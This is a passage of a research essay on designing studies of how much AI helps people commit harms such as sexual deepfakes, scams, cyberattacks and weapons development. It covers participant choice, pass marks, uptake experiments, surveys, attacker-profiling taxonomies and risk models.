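Most participants in the published trials were students, professionals or contractors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state which people, task, setting and AI product a result covers, and treat each study as evidence about that combination only. The right participants therefore depend on the harm being studied. For sexual deepfakes in schools, the closest lawful substitutes may be 18- and 19-year-olds with no technical training, who would edit harmless pictures of consenting volunteers. For romance scams, experienced call-centre staff would be a better human comparison than the university employees who competed with a language model in the WhatsApp experiment.

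Recruiting several kinds of people in one study would show who gains most from AI. In a 2024 OpenAI trial listed by Gupta and colleagues, 50 experts and 50 students answered questions about biological threats, and any gain from AI was at most mild. Splitting participants into groups leaves fewer people in each, so researchers need a larger study to see differences between groups.

The pass mark also has to fit the harm, so it has to be lower than professional quality. A MrDeepFakes seller would have rejected many pictures from nudify apps as poor quality, yet a crude fake can still humiliate someone. Researchers could ask people outside the study whether they recognise the person depicted, and ask victims' organisations where to set the pass mark for a harmful picture. For a cloned voice, the test could be whether a relative stays on the line for 30 seconds. Researchers should fix the pass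 mark before they see any results. If it is so low that almost everyone passes with or without the tool, the study will find no difference in completion.

Time, cost and repeat output would still show a difference in that case. Cui and colleagues found a general guide to a video model on 4chan that described cutting the time for one clip from 50 minutes to five. Completion would not change for someone who could already make the clip, but they could make 96 clips in an eight-hour day instead of nine. Researchers should record how long the first acceptable result takes, what it costs, how many more a participant can make in the next hour, and how many different people those results could target.

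*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with ratios and confidence intervals. The AI-alone result is especially useful for one-click tools, because if the tool does as well alone as with a novice, the novice's skill no longer matters. The remaining questions are who wants the product and who will use it.

Researchers disagree about the role of hypothesis tests in uplift studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their laboratory pilot that formal tests make little sense for these studies, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. By a standard approximation, a study using the stricter threshold would need 60 to 70 per cent more participants to have the same chance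 of detecting the same effect.

Description is the better guide when a study has ten participants, but a company cannot tell from it whether a gain is large enough to justify delaying a release. Estimating time and output with a range of uncertainty would serve both aims, and these measures also give more information per participant than a pass or fail result.

### Finding out who would start

However it is designed, a completion trial cannot show how many people outside it would attempt the task. Researchers could instead test how uptake of a harmless product depends on price, delay and embarrassment. They might offer several thousand people a comic portrait of a friend who has agreed to it. One group could order the portrait from an artist for $20 and wait a day, while the other could get it immediately for free. If 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second accepted, easier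 access would have raised participation fivefold.

The fivefold figure would apply to comic portraits. Someone who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend may put up with far more trouble than someone who wants a joke, so price may matter less to them. The experiment would be more informative about casual users, who probably account for much of the growth in participation anyway.

Surveys can measure actual abuse, but offenders have reason to lie. One technique hides individual answers. Researchers show half the respondents a list of four harmless activities and the other half the same list plus the abusive one, and ask only how many they have done. If the averages are 1.50 and 1.53, about 3 per cent have committed the abuse. But the estimate is imprecise. If answers have a standard deviation of one, a survey of 2,000 people gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A margin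 of one point would take roughly 150,000 people.

Asking people whether they have been targeted is easier, since they have less reason to hide it. Repeating the same questions every year would show whether the number of victims is rising, at least among people who know that a picture of them exists.

Companies could provide better evidence by releasing a risky feature country by country in random order, instead of everywhere at once as X did with Grok. Researchers could then compare abuse reports in countries with and without the feature, though users could get around the staggered release by pretending to be in another country. Random timing would only add evidence to a release the company had already decided on, and would not justify releasing a feature it expected to be harmful.

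### Describing the person a trial is meant to represent

AI developers often say little about which attackers they are guarding against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who led the computer-based biology trial) compared the safety policies of 12 developers. Four of the policies described no specific type of attacker for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them. The company Magic was unusually specific and described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

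Zhang proposes that researchers describe an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses prompts in existing products | Makes new technical breakthroughs |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
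| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and spends one to six months on the plan. This person hardly needs AI to explain biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether it helps with planning, and using participants with doctorates instead of undergraduates. Another example is a group of five criminals who have $50,000 to $1 million, less than a week, and little knowledge of their target. For them, the tests should cover research on the target and run over several sessions.

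Zhang defines the money attribute as what an attacker can buy, including services and staff, which supports letting the comparison group hire people. A study that models someone with $900 but forbids the comparison group to spend anything contradicts that profile.

For low-skill abuse, the price, the wait and the need to confide in a stranger changed. Zhang's taxonomy doesn't capture these changes because none of them is a property of the person. A 14-year-old with a nudify app would sit at the lowest level of all six attributes. A person who paid $87.50 for a MrDeepFakes video in 2023 could have had the same profile, except perhaps for needing a few days. This is a limit of scope, since Zhang designed the taxonomy for weapons and cyberattacks and chose attributes that measure capacity.

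Researchers studying common abuse could add the strength of the person's motive, measured by how much cost, delay or risk of exposure they would tolerate. They could also add access to the target, since a classmate already has a photo and an audience while a stranger has to find both. They should also list what the person's budget could buy at the time of the study.

### Putting numbers on the attackers

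Murray and colleagues account for participation in their cyber-risk models by estimating the number of attackers. They call the change in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and the change in the number of attempts "volume uplift". In the 4chan example, efficacy uplift is 4.2 and volume uplift is 15.

The numbers come from people's judgement of what AI test scores imply. For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult security problems. They gave a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value, discussed their answers, and estimated again. The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce estimates in the role of five experts.

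The language model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if three were each 70 per cent lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 per cent of the human figure. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

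Part of the agreement on probabilities arises because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But the human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities. People who know cybersecurity well can roughly agree on whether an attack would work, but they know much less about how many people would attempt it. Deepfake cases suggest that how many people try can matter more than whether an attack would work.

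This also weakens an earlier result from the same models, that no single factor accounts for most of the added risk. In the other eight scenarios, only the language model estimated the effect of AI, and one expert checked its figures for implausible values. If it gave low figures for the number of attackers there too, the models understate how much of the risk comes from having more attackers. Nobody knows whether the human estimates or the language model's are closer to the truth, because no data link AI test scores to real attacks.

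Murray and colleagues discuss two limitations of their models that matter for one-click tools. The models handle one type of attacker at a time, so they can't easily represent a chain in which one criminal sells access to another. They also work poorly when the starting number is zero, because a percentage increase can't describe a group that has only just appeared. Fourteen-year-olds who make fake nudes of dozens of classmates are close to being such a group. Researchers have to estimate absolute numbers for a group like this, and surveys of victims are the best available source.

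### Objections

#### Trials cannot observe people entering a market

Volunteers in an uptake experiment know that researchers are watching and that nothing illegal will happen, so their response to a free comic portrait may have little to do with a decision to commit abuse. The absolute numbers from such an experiment are therefore a poor guide to real abuse, but researchers could still check whether the ratio it finds matches what happens when a real service changes its price or adds a safeguard. If free access raised uptake about fivefold in both, the experiment would be a reasonable guide to the next service of that kind. No such check exists for terrorism, so estimates of participation will still rest on judgement. Researchers should publish those estimates separately from the measured results so that readers can substitute their own.

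#### Common abuse may be a poor guide to mass-casualty weapons

Very few people want to kill thousands, and anyone who does has to obtain materials and do difficult physical work, neither of which is needed to make a picture. On 4chan, completion could rise at most 4.4-fold, from 22.6 to 100 per cent, so any increase beyond that had to come from participation and attempts. By contrast, if only one in 1,000 attempts to build a weapon succeeds, completion could rise as much as 1,000-fold.

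Suppose 1,000 people have such a motive, 1 per cent of them try each year and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year. Tripling participation raises it to 0.03, while raising the success rate to one in 50 raises it to 0.2. For weapons, laboratory trials that test whether people can complete the task therefore remain the most important kind of study, and researchers should not multiply their results by a factor taken from sexual deepfakes.

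The abuse cases still raise the question of whether someone seeking a weapon could buy the limiting step. A trial in which all participants do the laboratory work themselves cannot answer it. Researchers could let novices with and without AI commission lawful, harmless laboratory work within a fixed budget, and test whether AI helps them specify and manage it. That would cost more, and safety reviewers might reasonably refuse some versions or keep the results secret.

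#### Some one-click users would have paid a producer anyway

If people who use a one-click tool would otherwise have paid a skilled producer for fakes, the tool changed who supplied them, and the harm would have happened without it. The size of this effect differs between markets. On MrDeepFakes, only 707 people publicly requested paid work in more than five years. Even if 100 times as many had commissioned work privately, the total would be about 71,000, while nudify sites now receive about 40 million visitors a month. Assuming that only one visitor in 100 uses the sites for abuse, that is 400,000 people a month. Some of them return every month, but former customers of producers could hardly account for most of the use.

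The objection is much stronger for cybercrime. Customers could already rent attacks cheaply, so many users of new AI tools may be former customers of those services or experienced criminals saving time. Researchers could detect this with a comparison group that can hire a producer, since its members would do almost as well as those with AI. AI use can also replace a different kind of harm, as when a pupil makes a fake picture instead of leaking a real one. Researchers would have to ask about both to notice this.

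#### Field data arrive after release

Surveys and market figures can show a tool's harm only after people have suffered it. Grok produced millions of sexualised images in less time than most surveys take to design. Data from earlier products can still inform decisions about new ones. People have used a series of nudify tools on others without consent since 2019, so a company launching an image editor in 2026 does not need a new trial to establish that people will misuse it this way.

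A company can also decide before launch what it will measure and the level at which it will withdraw the feature. It might check a random sample of altered photos every day and switch the feature off if more than a set share sexualise a real person who has not consented. If the true rate were 3 per cent, a daily sample of 1,000 photos would estimate it with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Reviewers would need privacy rules, and often could not tell whether the person in a photo had consented.

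This kind of monitoring works only while the company controls the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a downloadable model cannot by default see how people use it. The two-stage trial with builders and novices would have to come before such a model is released, because the developer cannot shut off access afterwards.
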